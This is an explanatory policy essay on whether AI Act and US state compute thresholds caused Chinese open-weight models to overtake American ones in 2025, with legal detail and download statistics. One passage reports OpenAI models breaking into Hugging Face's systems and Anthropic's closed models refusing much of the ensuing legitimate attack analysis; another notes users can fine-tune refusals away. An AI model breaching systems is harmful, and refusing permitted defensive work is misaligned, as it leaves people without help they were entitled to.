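# Do frontier AI rules weaken American open-weight models against Chinese ones?

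## Open-weight models and the claim that rules hold American ones back

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In late 2024 the most popular ones were American, led by Meta's Llama family. Lambert and Brand (2026) track about 1,500 open language models in *The ATOM Report* and find that Chinese models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen family, took the lead in the summer of 2025.

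People disagree about the cause, and some technology companies and policy groups blame regulation. The European Union's AI Act and some American state laws impose duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. These critics argue that such duties burden developers who publish their weights the most, and that American developers therefore publish less than they otherwise would. Judging that argument requires knowing what publishing weights involves, what other people do with them, and which computation the laws count.

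### What a developer hands over

A model's weights are numbers, and the model is little more than those numbers and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. When someone types a question, the program turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. During training, an algorithm runs through enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts each weight to improve the predictions. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family has about 0.6 billion, few enough for an ordinary laptop. Anyone with the weights file and hardware big enough to run it can use the model without the developer knowing.

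Most commercial AI doesn't work like that. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes many levels of access between secrecy and full openness. People can use Midjourney's image generator only through the company's own application. Anthropic sold access to Claude 4 through a programming interface (API), which let customers send requests from their own software and pay for the replies. OpenAI also let customers fine-tune GPT-5, or train it a little further on their own examples, but the altered model stayed on OpenAI's machines. Customers who use Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1 can get the model file itself.

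Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source", usually wrongly. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, the Open Source Initiative, requires all the necessary code, data and parameters, on legal terms that the organisation approves. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Llama does not qualify because Meta's licence restricts what users may do and Meta has not published the training code. Most developers of downloadable models also keep their data and training code private. Lambert and Brand settle on "open-weight" as the most precise term for what they measure, because they count any weights that people can download, whatever the licence says.

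The AI Act's definition of "open source" falls between the two. It requires a licence that allows free access, use, modification and distribution, and the weights, architecture and information on usage must be public, but the training data itself need not be. The definition matters because the Act exempts open-source models from some of its duties. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) warned that an interpretation as strict as the Open Source Initiative's would exclude Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek from the exemption, while a loose one might let highly capable and risky models escape scrutiny.

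### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that keeps its model's weights private controls all access to it. The company can log requests, close an account, fix a flaw for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that the US Commerce Department cut off access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026 over fears about hacking, and that both were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. The day after the cutoff, the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, published the weights of its GLM-5.2. Because those weights were public, no government could cut off access to GLM-5.2 in the same way.

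Copies of an open-weight model spread beyond its developer's control. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers. But anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Safeguards are just as hard to enforce. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can train them to stop refusing.

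In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They found that as people adapt and republish models, the licences drift from restrictive commercial ones towards permissive ones, sometimes departing from the original developer's terms.

The opposing camps agree that developers lose exclusive control of a model once they release its weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) traces many of the risks people associate with open models to this loss. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open weights that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, acknowledges that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same observation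 a few days after the letter appeared, but drew a more cautious conclusion.

### Derivatives and distillation

A derivative is a model that someone makes by fine-tuning or adapting another developer's published weights. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new material. An adapter is a small set of extra weights used with the originals. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so the model runs on cheaper hardware. Some developers also merge the weights of several models into one.

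Laufer and colleagues found 146 derivatives of IBM's language model Granite 3.1 over five generations. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations came directly from IBM's model, and all the later generations descended from two of those fine-tunes. A count of derivatives depends on whether it includes repackaged copies like the thirteen quantizations, and Lambert and Brand leave out the kinds that people upload only to run a model on their own machines.

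The main reason to start from someone else's base model is to save money. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapting one costs a tiny fraction of that. Bengio and colleagues cite models adapted for under-resourced minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. Firms can also keep sensitive data on their own computers. The signatories of the open letter stress that a customer who holds the weights does not depend on a single supplier.

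Sometimes only an open model will do the job. When OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with Anthropic's closed models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like carrying one out. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face then turned to a quantized GLM-5.2 that the American chipmaker Nvidia had made from Z.ai's weights.

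An American company published that model, but a Chinese company trained the base it was derived from, so it is not obvious which country should get the credit. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) treats both ways of assigning credit as valid, and in some of its analyses credits the developer of the base. The base seems to me more relevant to the argument about national leadership, because most of the training went into it and everyone downstream starts from it.

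Distillation, which is easy to confuse with this, needs no weights. A developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains another model, usually a smaller one, to produce similar answers. This also works on closed models, through the interface that paying customers use. Amodei says that distillation takes far less computation than training from scratch and lets Chinese companies build better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow. The signatories of the open letter call it a widely used and legitimate technique. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, calls the term "somewhat elastic" and says that any wrong is in how a company got access, for instance through fraudulent accounts. Distillation matters here because it gives companies a motive to restrict access to their strong models even without government compute rules.

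### Training compute as a legal trigger

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to set a model's weights, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount above which a law imposes duties or presumes that a model is highly capable. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) in the AI Act and 10^26 in California's law on frontier models. Lawmakers like the measure because developers can estimate it before training a model and outsiders can check it. It also loosely tracks capability and risk, as *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper defending the method, argues. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more skeptical. Algorithms get more out of each FLOP every year, so a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated, and compute doesn't measure how many people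 will use a model. If lawmakers use compute at all, the report recommends it as a simple first filter to identify developers who may need closer scrutiny.

### The deterrence claim, link by link

The deterrence claim holds that duties of this kind caused American developers to withhold or limit open-weight releases. As an explanation of China's lead it is a chain of four links:

1. A rule applies to the model.
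2. The rule adds cost or legal risk to an open release.
3. An American developer therefore withholds the weights or limits the release.
4. Chinese models take the place that the American model would have filled.

The claim fails if any one of its links is false, which makes it more demanding than it sounds. Someone who thinks each of the four links has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all four together only about a 40% chance.

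Whether a rule applies to a given model depends mostly on numerical thresholds, and a model below a threshold has none of the duties it triggers. An IEEE Spectrum commentary raised concerns about a chilling effect on everyday developers but acknowledged that few models then in existence would meet the thresholds, and that the first to do so would come from rich firms able to comply.

The argument about cost and legal risk is the best developed part of the case, and it rests on the fact that nobody can recall released weights. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* argues that broad liability, or a duty to monitor and control a model, falls disproportionately on open-weight developers, who cannot see or control what happens downstream. Such rules would favour closed models without mentioning them. The IEEE Spectrum commentary gives the example of a US executive order, since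 revoked, which required developers of models above its threshold to report who could access the weights. A closed developer can list those people, but an open-weight developer cannot, because anyone can download the weights.

A rule can burden developers without changing their decisions about what to release. A decision not to publish leaves little trace. A company may also keep its weights private for several reasons at once, and regulation is the most convenient one to mention in public. So evidence that a rule caused an American developer to hold back has to come mainly from what companies did and when, with their own explanations as weaker support.

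The last step of the claim, in which a Chinese model takes the place of a missing American one, has a plausible mechanism. The R Street Institute argues that each time the United States makes its own models harder to get or less reliable, it merely redirects users to other options. But its main example is the 18-day shutdown of Fable and Mythos, which were closed models under an export control. That case shows at most that users will move when access fails, not whether a compute threshold ever kept American weights off the market. And if Chinese models would have won those users anyway, on price or quality, then the rule didn't cause the switch, even if it did hold back an American release.

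Much of the advocacy is also about future harm. Brookings calls new policies that impede open-weight developers the greatest "potential threat" to American leadership in AI, and the signatories of the open letter warn against "premature restrictions" that would drive innovation overseas. Neither claims that the thresholds already in law caused the Chinese lead of 2025, so their warnings could be sound even if the deterrence claim is false.

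Two other explanations compete with the claim that rules hold American open-weight models back. The first is that American companies keep their best weights private because selling access pays better, while Chinese companies gain from giving theirs away. On this view, government policies other than compute thresholds, such as state support in China, widen the gap. The second is that developers withhold some weights because publishing them would be dangerous, which a careful company might decide even without a law.

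Three tests can help to tell these accounts apart. The first is whether the thresholds cover the models that people actually download and adapt. If they mostly don't, the causal chain fails at its first step for most of the market. The second is whether American open-weight releases slowed when the rules took effect, though a company may change its plans as soon as it expects a rule. The third is whether Chinese developers have the same duties. If they do, and regulators enforce them equally, the rules can hardly explain why Chinese models gained on American ones.

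## What the compute-threshold rules require of an open-weight developer

An American company that uploads a model's weights to Hugging Face comes under the AI Act even if it has no office in Europe and gives the model away. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a first upload to a public repository as placing the model on the EU market. The company that developed the model, rather than the website hosting it, is then the "provider", the Act's term for the party with the legal duties. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

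How much the Act then requires depends mainly on training compute.

### From 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP

The duties start with "general-purpose AI models", which can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Act gives no compute figure for this category, so the Commission set an indicative test. A model generally qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion weights on a large dataset, so the Act covers some models small enough to run on a laptop. There are exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, but an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is.

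Article 51 sets a threshold a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that it was still 10^25 after the EU amended the Act in July 2026.

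The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It has to consider the model's size, benchmark results and reach, among other things, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Registration counts work for a company that sells access through accounts, but people who download weights often don't register with the developer, so a very popular open-weight model may have few registered users.

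Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or after the developer learns that it will. Developers book computing capacity well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above that threshold. The notice is modest, containing the estimated compute to two significant figures and an explanation of how the developer arrived at it. But it may be due long before the developer has decided whether to publish the weights.

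A developer can contest the classification in the same notice by arguing that its model, despite the compute, does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission accepts benchmark results as evidence, including forecasts if training is unfinished, and it looks at how far the model exceeds the threshold. It also regards "most advanced" as a moving standard. An open-weight developer that trails the frontier and lands just above 10^25 FLOP therefore has a real argument, which gets stronger each year. Safeguards don't help the argument, because the Commission considers that a model with good mitigations still poses the risks they address. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case and stop only if it accepts the argument.

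### What the open-source exemption is worth

Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep a technical file for regulators, give documentation to companies that build the model into their products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Article 54 also requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

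Under the open-source exemption, developers don't have to keep a technical file, write documentation for other companies, or appoint a representative. The Commission reasons that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been open about the model. But publishing weights reveals little about the training data, so developers still need a copyright policy and a training summary.

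| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Other model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file for regulators (Art. 53) | No | Yes | Yes, with more on testing |
| Documentation for companies building on the model (Art. 53) | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is based elsewhere (Art. 54) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy (Art. 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
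| Public summary of training content (Art. 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission (Art. 52) | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity (Art. 55) | No | No | Yes |

A developer whose open model crosses 10^25 FLOP loses the exemptions in the first three rows, but the added burden is fairly small. The technical file covers the model's design and the reasons for it, the sources and filtering of the training data, and the compute and energy used. A serious developer already has most of this, and hands it over only on request, under confidentiality rules. The documentation for other companies overlaps heavily with what the developer had to publish to qualify for the exemption, such as the model's limitations and the tools needed to run it. The representative keeps copies of the file for ten years, deals with the authorities, and must resign if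 it believes the developer is breaking the law. These duties require lawyers and some engineers' time, which cost little compared with a training run of that size.

The open-source exemption has never covered the last two rows. If the EU extended it to models with systemic risk, their developers would have less paperwork and would not need a representative, but they would still have every duty in Article 55. Critics who object that the Act denies the exemption to the strongest open models are therefore objecting to the less burdensome requirements.

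Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. These duties apply to closed models too, so they put open-weight developers at a disadvantage only if they are harder to meet once the weights are public.

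The copyright policy and the training summary apply to every model above the lower compute threshold, whatever its licence. These may be the least welcome of the ordinary duties, since most developers of downloadable models keep their training data private. But they also apply to closed models and to models far below 10^25 FLOP, so they cannot explain why a developer would hold back only its largest open models.

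### Which licences qualify, and why Llama's does not

To earn the exemption, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that meets the Act's conditions, which the Commission's guidelines read strictly. A licence fails if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses, or restricts use once a product passes a certain number of users. The developer may require people to give credit and to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups.

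The developer must not charge for the model either, and the Commission counts several indirect methods as charging:

- free academic use combined with paid commercial use, or payment above a certain scale
- compulsory purchases of support or training
- hosting the model only on the developer's own site, behind a fee or alongside paid advertising
- requiring personal data in exchange for access, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security

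A company can publish its weights and keep the exemption while selling optional services, such as a premium version with extra features. The rules therefore allow the common practice of giving away a model and selling services around it.

Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires a company to obtain separate permission, which Meta can refuse, if its products had more than 700 million monthly active users when the model came out. The Commission lists this kind of user-scale limit as disqualifying. The limit may also count as charging above a certain scale, though the licence names no price. Other terms are less clear-cut. Products must display "Built with Llama" and the names of derivatives must start with "Llama", which goes a little beyond ordinary credit but is probably acceptable. The licence forbids many uses, and some of these bans would be easier to defend as safety measures than others.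 It also withholds Llama 4's image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU, which removes the right of access for the users the Act is meant to serve.

Only a handful of companies have 700 million users, but the clause disqualifies every Llama model that carries it from the exemption, including those trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Meta could fix this for its smaller models by changing the licence. Alibaba released its Qwen3 weights under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both are standard software licences that require little more than keeping the copyright notice, and both should pass the licence test easily. So where Meta has more paperwork for a Llama model than a Chinese developer has for a model of similar size, the difference comes from a clause Meta wrote to keep its largest rivals from using Llama freely.

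### Duties that last as long as the model

The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its main training run and includes everything the developer later does to it, before and after release. The developer of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing and mitigating risk throughout that life. Most of the practical detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document that independent experts drafted to show how companies can meet their duties. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind its safety and security chapter.

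A company that signs the chapter writes a framework setting out which risks it would consider unacceptable. It finalises the framework at least two weeks before release and reviews it at least every 12 months after that. Before release, the company also sends the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision to release the model, describes the tests, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Smaller companies may give less detail. These requirements are no harder to meet for an open model than for a closed one.

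The work that continues after release depends much more on how the company distributes the model.

The duty to guard the weights against theft ends when the developer publishes them. It does not apply to a model less capable than one people can already download. An open-weight developer therefore has less security work than a closed one, and a developer catching up with the best open models has less than the leader.

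**Access for outside testers.** A signatory must give independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights is one accepted way to do this.

**Monitoring.** An open-weight developer cannot log use as a closed one can, but the Code does not require logs. Its examples of monitoring include feedback forms, rewards for people who report flaws, and watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse. An open-weight developer can do all of these, although these methods won't detect a careful criminal who runs the model in private.

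Publishing a model's weights makes the Code's safeguard requirement harder to meet. The Code requires safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. Several of the measures it suggests, such as filtering inputs and outputs or admitting vetted users first, work only while the developer runs the model itself. It also suggests keeping the weights private for an initial period. Removing dangerous material from the training data still works after release, but refusals may not, because users can train them out.

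If a model's risks are no longer acceptable, a signatory commits to restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. Article 93 of the Act separately allows the Commission to request these measures. A developer that has published weights can take down its own copy and stop distributing it, but Article 93 contains no special rule for copies that other people already have.

An open-weight developer has to decide almost everything before it uploads the weights. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for people disabling the safeguards, and the report to the AI Office has to compare the model's risks with the safeguards in place against its risks when testers draw out everything it can do. Anyone about to publish weights should assume that the second set of risks applies. If those risks are unacceptable, the Code does not allow the developer to go ahead. If they are acceptable, the developer's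 later duties are limited to some monitoring and reporting.

Read this way, the Act stands in the way only of strong open-weight models that would be dangerous without safeguards, which a cautious company might keep private anyway. An open-weight developer can fairly reply that nobody has settled what "acceptable" means, and that it can't retrieve released copies if its own judgment proves wrong. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of $100 billion risks up to $3 billion. The uncertainty about what is acceptable supports the deterrence claim better than the lost exemption does.

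The rules on modified models ease the worry somewhat. The original developer's model includes only changes that the developer makes or commissions. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and then has to document only the changes. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP of additional training. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently come close to this threshold, so nearly everyone who adapts open models has no duties as a provider. However, when judging the model's risk, the original developer still has to allow for others removing its refusals, which takes only a tiny fraction of the compute that would make them providers.

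### Signing the Code, or not

A company can comply without signing the Code, and Meta has refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must tell the AI Office how it meets its duties by other means. The Commission suggests comparing the company's measures with the Code's, and warns that the AI Office may send non-signatories more requests for information and access to their models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may consider their commitments when setting fines.

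The Council of the EU (2026) notes in the preamble to the July amendment that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and that signing one creates no presumption of compliance. Only a harmonised European standard does. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU. An open-weight developer that signs therefore gets a clearer list of things to do and somewhat gentler supervision, but still risks the Commission disagreeing with its judgement about an irreversible release.

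The Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with information requests, recalls or fines until 2 August 2026. The Commission said that during that first year the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Models already on the market before August 2025, including Llama 4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers therefore faced little risk of fines under the Act in 2025, when Chinese models took the lead, though they could already see that enforcement was coming.

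### California and New York: disclosure above 10^26 FLOP

American state laws set their compute threshold at ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

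Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, including the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish summaries of its risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risks as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

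SB 53 neither exempts open-weight models nor places a special burden on them. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify and copy, so publishing weights triggers the release report just as opening an API does. The framework has to explain how the company protects its *unreleased* weights, wording that allows for their release. The law does not require official approval, a shutdown switch or a recall. A large company that publishes a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP has to explain its reasoning publicly and keep its promises, which it can do about as easily for an open model as for a closed one.

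New York's RAISE Act is now close to California's law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been a serious problem for open-weight developers, who would have had to answer for uses they could not control. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that dropped the prohibition and adopted California's approach of published frameworks and its $500 million revenue test. New York gives developers less time than California to report a safety incident, 72 hours, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it can have influenced releases so far only if developers anticipated it.

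Much of the fear about American rules and open weights goes back to SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build in a way to shut it down completely. Early critics objected that nobody can shut down weights that other people hold, and the legislature limited the duty to copies the developer controlled. The provisions on derivatives were a bigger problem for open-weight developers. A developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor derivatives of it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have remained responsible for a fine-tuned version unless someone else had spent at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. An open-weight developer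 would thus have been responsible for most versions of its model that other people fine-tuned. Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models while smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has neither the shutdown duty nor the provisions on derivatives.

### Bills before Congress

No federal law sets duties by training compute. Three proposals in Congress would go well beyond the state laws, but none had passed as of 4 December 2026. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 comparison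 in the newsletter Transformer. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models act in unintended ways that harm third parties.

Requiring approval before release would affect open-weight models far more than any rule now in force. A regulator can reverse its approval of a closed model because the company can still restrict or withdraw it. Approval of an open release would be final in practice, and it would cover every fine-tuned version that anyone later makes. A careful regulator would probably demand more evidence before approving the release of weights than before approving an API, and might let a developer sell access to a model but not publish its weights. Developers would then have a legal reason to keep their models closed, even if the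 statute never mentioned open weights.

The liability provisions in the SAFE AI Act draft raise a similar problem. A company that hosts its own model can shut it down when it starts causing harm, which limits the damages the company has to pay, but a company that has published the weights can't shut down other people's copies. The effect on open-weight developers would depend largely on whether lawmakers held the original developer responsible or whoever modified and ran the model, the question that made SB 1047 so contentious.

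## How Chinese open models overtook American ones in 2025

Chinese open-weight models passed American ones in quality in December 2024. Over the next six months, they became the models that developers adapted most often and that users of one large online service ran most often. They passed American models in total downloads only at the end of July 2025, days before the AI Act's duties began to apply.

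### Quality first, downloads last

Lambert and Brand compare quality using two rankings published by other organisations, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Arena's visitors see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one, and Arena turns the votes into a chess-style rating. Lambert and Brand compared the ratings of the best open model from each region at each date. DeepSeek's V3 put China ahead of the United States in December 2024, and the lead had grown by January 2026. The Intelligence Index combines scores on standard academic tests. China's best open model reached 68.4 on it in January 2026, about four times the best Chinese score 18 months earlier.

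The research firm SemiAnalysis also dates the Chinese lead to December 2024, based on an average of four benchmarks. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 in July 2024. DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 that December, almost level with OpenAI's closed GPT-4o at 95.5. A year later, 22 releases from five Chinese companies ranked above the best American open model on Arena, according to a Stanford University analysis reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

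Chinese open models lead American ones by much less in quality than in use. Lambert and Brand suggest that a small edge in quality is enough to produce a large lead in use, since people choosing an open model usually pick the best one available.

Chinese models soon took the lead in derivatives too. Lambert and Brand count a model as a derivative if its uploader tagged it with the model it started from and it has more than five downloads. China's share of each month's new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, when Qwen alone had 69%. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's breakthrough as early as June 2024, but they also say that spam caused most of that month's spike, and Meta had its best half-year straight afterwards. Early 2025 is a safer date. In the Stanford data, Alibaba and DeepSeek dominate fine-tuning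 from January 2025, and Chinese base models accounted for 63% of new fine-tunes that September.

European developers lost the most share, falling from 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026. Almost all of the European share belonged to the French company Mistral, which alone had 57% in December 2023. The AI Act is hard to blame, because Meta took the lead from Mistral during 2024, a year before the Act's duties applied, and Qwen then took it from Meta. Downloads of European models still rose 2.5-fold in the year to March 2026, but everyone else's rose faster.

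Total downloads were the last measure on which Chinese models passed American ones. In March 2025 the American models that Lambert and Brand track had 177 million downloads and the Chinese ones had 97 million. By the end of July China was 23 million ahead, and by March 2026 it had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for the United States and 163 million for Europe. Chinese models must have taken the lead in monthly downloads well before July, because closing an 80 million gap and building a 23 million lead in five months required them to gain about 20 million a month on average.

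Alibaba accounts for most downloads of Chinese open models. Its Qwen models passed Meta's Llama in September 2025, with 325.4 million downloads to 323.7 million, and by March 2026 they had 942.1 million to Llama's 476 million. All other Chinese developers together had about 210 million, less than a third of the American total. Any explanation of China's lead in downloads, including the deterrence claim, therefore mainly has to explain why Alibaba did so well.

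The series calls for some caution. Lambert has an interest in an alarming trend, because he also runs the ATOM Project, which campaigns for American investment in open models. The method also changed in the summer of 2025, just as Chinese models overtook American ones. Until 10 July the series used historical Hugging Face data with suspicious spikes removed, and from August it used its authors' own daily counts without that filter. Some of the later growth may be spikes that the filter would have removed. The gap of 428 million is probably too large for that alone to explain, and the other measures moved in the same direction.

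### Why published shares range from 17% to 44%

Anyone who looks up China's share of open-model downloads will find several very different numbers. Most of the difference comes from what people count.

Longpre and colleagues counted nearly everything on Hugging Face, including image generators, speech models and embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it. They used the site's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, counted at most one download per user per day, and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of downloads.

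The ranking of countries also excludes models more than a year old, because automated systems keep downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running models, downloads the small, outdated model OPT-125M whenever its developers run their automatic tests. By this count, China had 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and the United States had 15.8%.

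Both shares look small because more than half of the downloads are not assigned to any country. Models uploaded by individuals with no stated affiliation drew 33.8% of downloads, and those from international or online groups drew another 23.8%. One of these groups, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, almost as much as China's entire share. It repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers, and the ranking counts those downloads under its name even when Alibaba or Meta trained the original. Lambert and Brand avoid this problem because they track only models from known developers, which they can assign to a region.

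Hugging Face's spring report (2026) put China's share of downloads over the past year at 41%. *Çin'in açık kaynaklı yapay zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%, and says the figures cover large language models. That restriction would explain how the two countries could have 77% between them, even though the Hugging Face report attributes about half of all downloads on the site to individuals and groups without a country. The shares are too large to fit unless the 41% covers a narrower set of models. The four people who wrote the Hugging Face report also worked on the study by Longpre and colleagues, so the two figures hardly reflect a disagreement between rival camps.

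The Decoder published an even higher figure, 44.2% for China against 27.9% for the United States, and credited it to Longpre and colleagues. It is based on 2.7 billion Chinese downloads of new models in 2025. Their paper counts only 2.2 billion downloads from all countries over five years, so The Decoder's figure must use a different count. It probably comes from their public dashboard, which uses raw download numbers and which they describe as less precise.

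| Source | Models covered | Period | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models from known developers | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| Longpre and colleagues | All kinds, under a year old, one download per user per day | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | Apparently language models | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
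| The Decoder | New models of all kinds, apparently raw counts | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |

China leads in every row, by about 1 to 21 percentage points. The ranking by Longpre and colleagues is better for seeing how the whole open-model community has changed, including hobbyist image-makers. The count by Lambert and Brand is more useful for an argument about regulation, because the compute thresholds are aimed mainly at developers of large general-purpose models, not at people who upload adapters for drawing in a particular style.

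The two studies also differ on which Chinese company has the most downloads. In the ranking by Longpre and colleagues, DeepSeek has 9.6% of downloads and Qwen 4.6%. In Lambert and Brand's totals, Qwen has several times as many as DeepSeek. Longpre and colleagues count only one download per user per day, which probably explains much of the difference. If a company's test system fetches a small Qwen model fifty times a day, they count one download, while Lambert and Brand count fifty. So Qwen's total probably includes many automated downloads, while DeepSeek's R1, which caused a sensation in January 2025, attracted many separate users.

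### What download counts miss, and what inflates them

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, including requests from automated software. A firm whose system fetches a fresh copy for every test can generate thousands of downloads, while a firm that downloads a model once and copies it to its own servers can serve millions of customers and add only one. Cloud companies often keep their own copies too. Hugging Face's figures also leave out downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope in China, which probably understates the Chinese total.

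The distortion can be large. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarises the site's own report on January to August 2026. A small embedding model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, more than Lambert and Brand recorded for all Chinese language models combined over more than two years. It had only 5,156 likes. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none from 2026.

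Lambert and Brand exclude embedding models, which removes the worst of the distortion from automated downloads. But automated systems also favour small language models, and Alibaba publishes many of them. Six of its small Qwen3 models drew 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, as many as OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese companies combined. Hugging Face agrees that automated testing inflates the numbers for small models, but thinks the preference for them is real.

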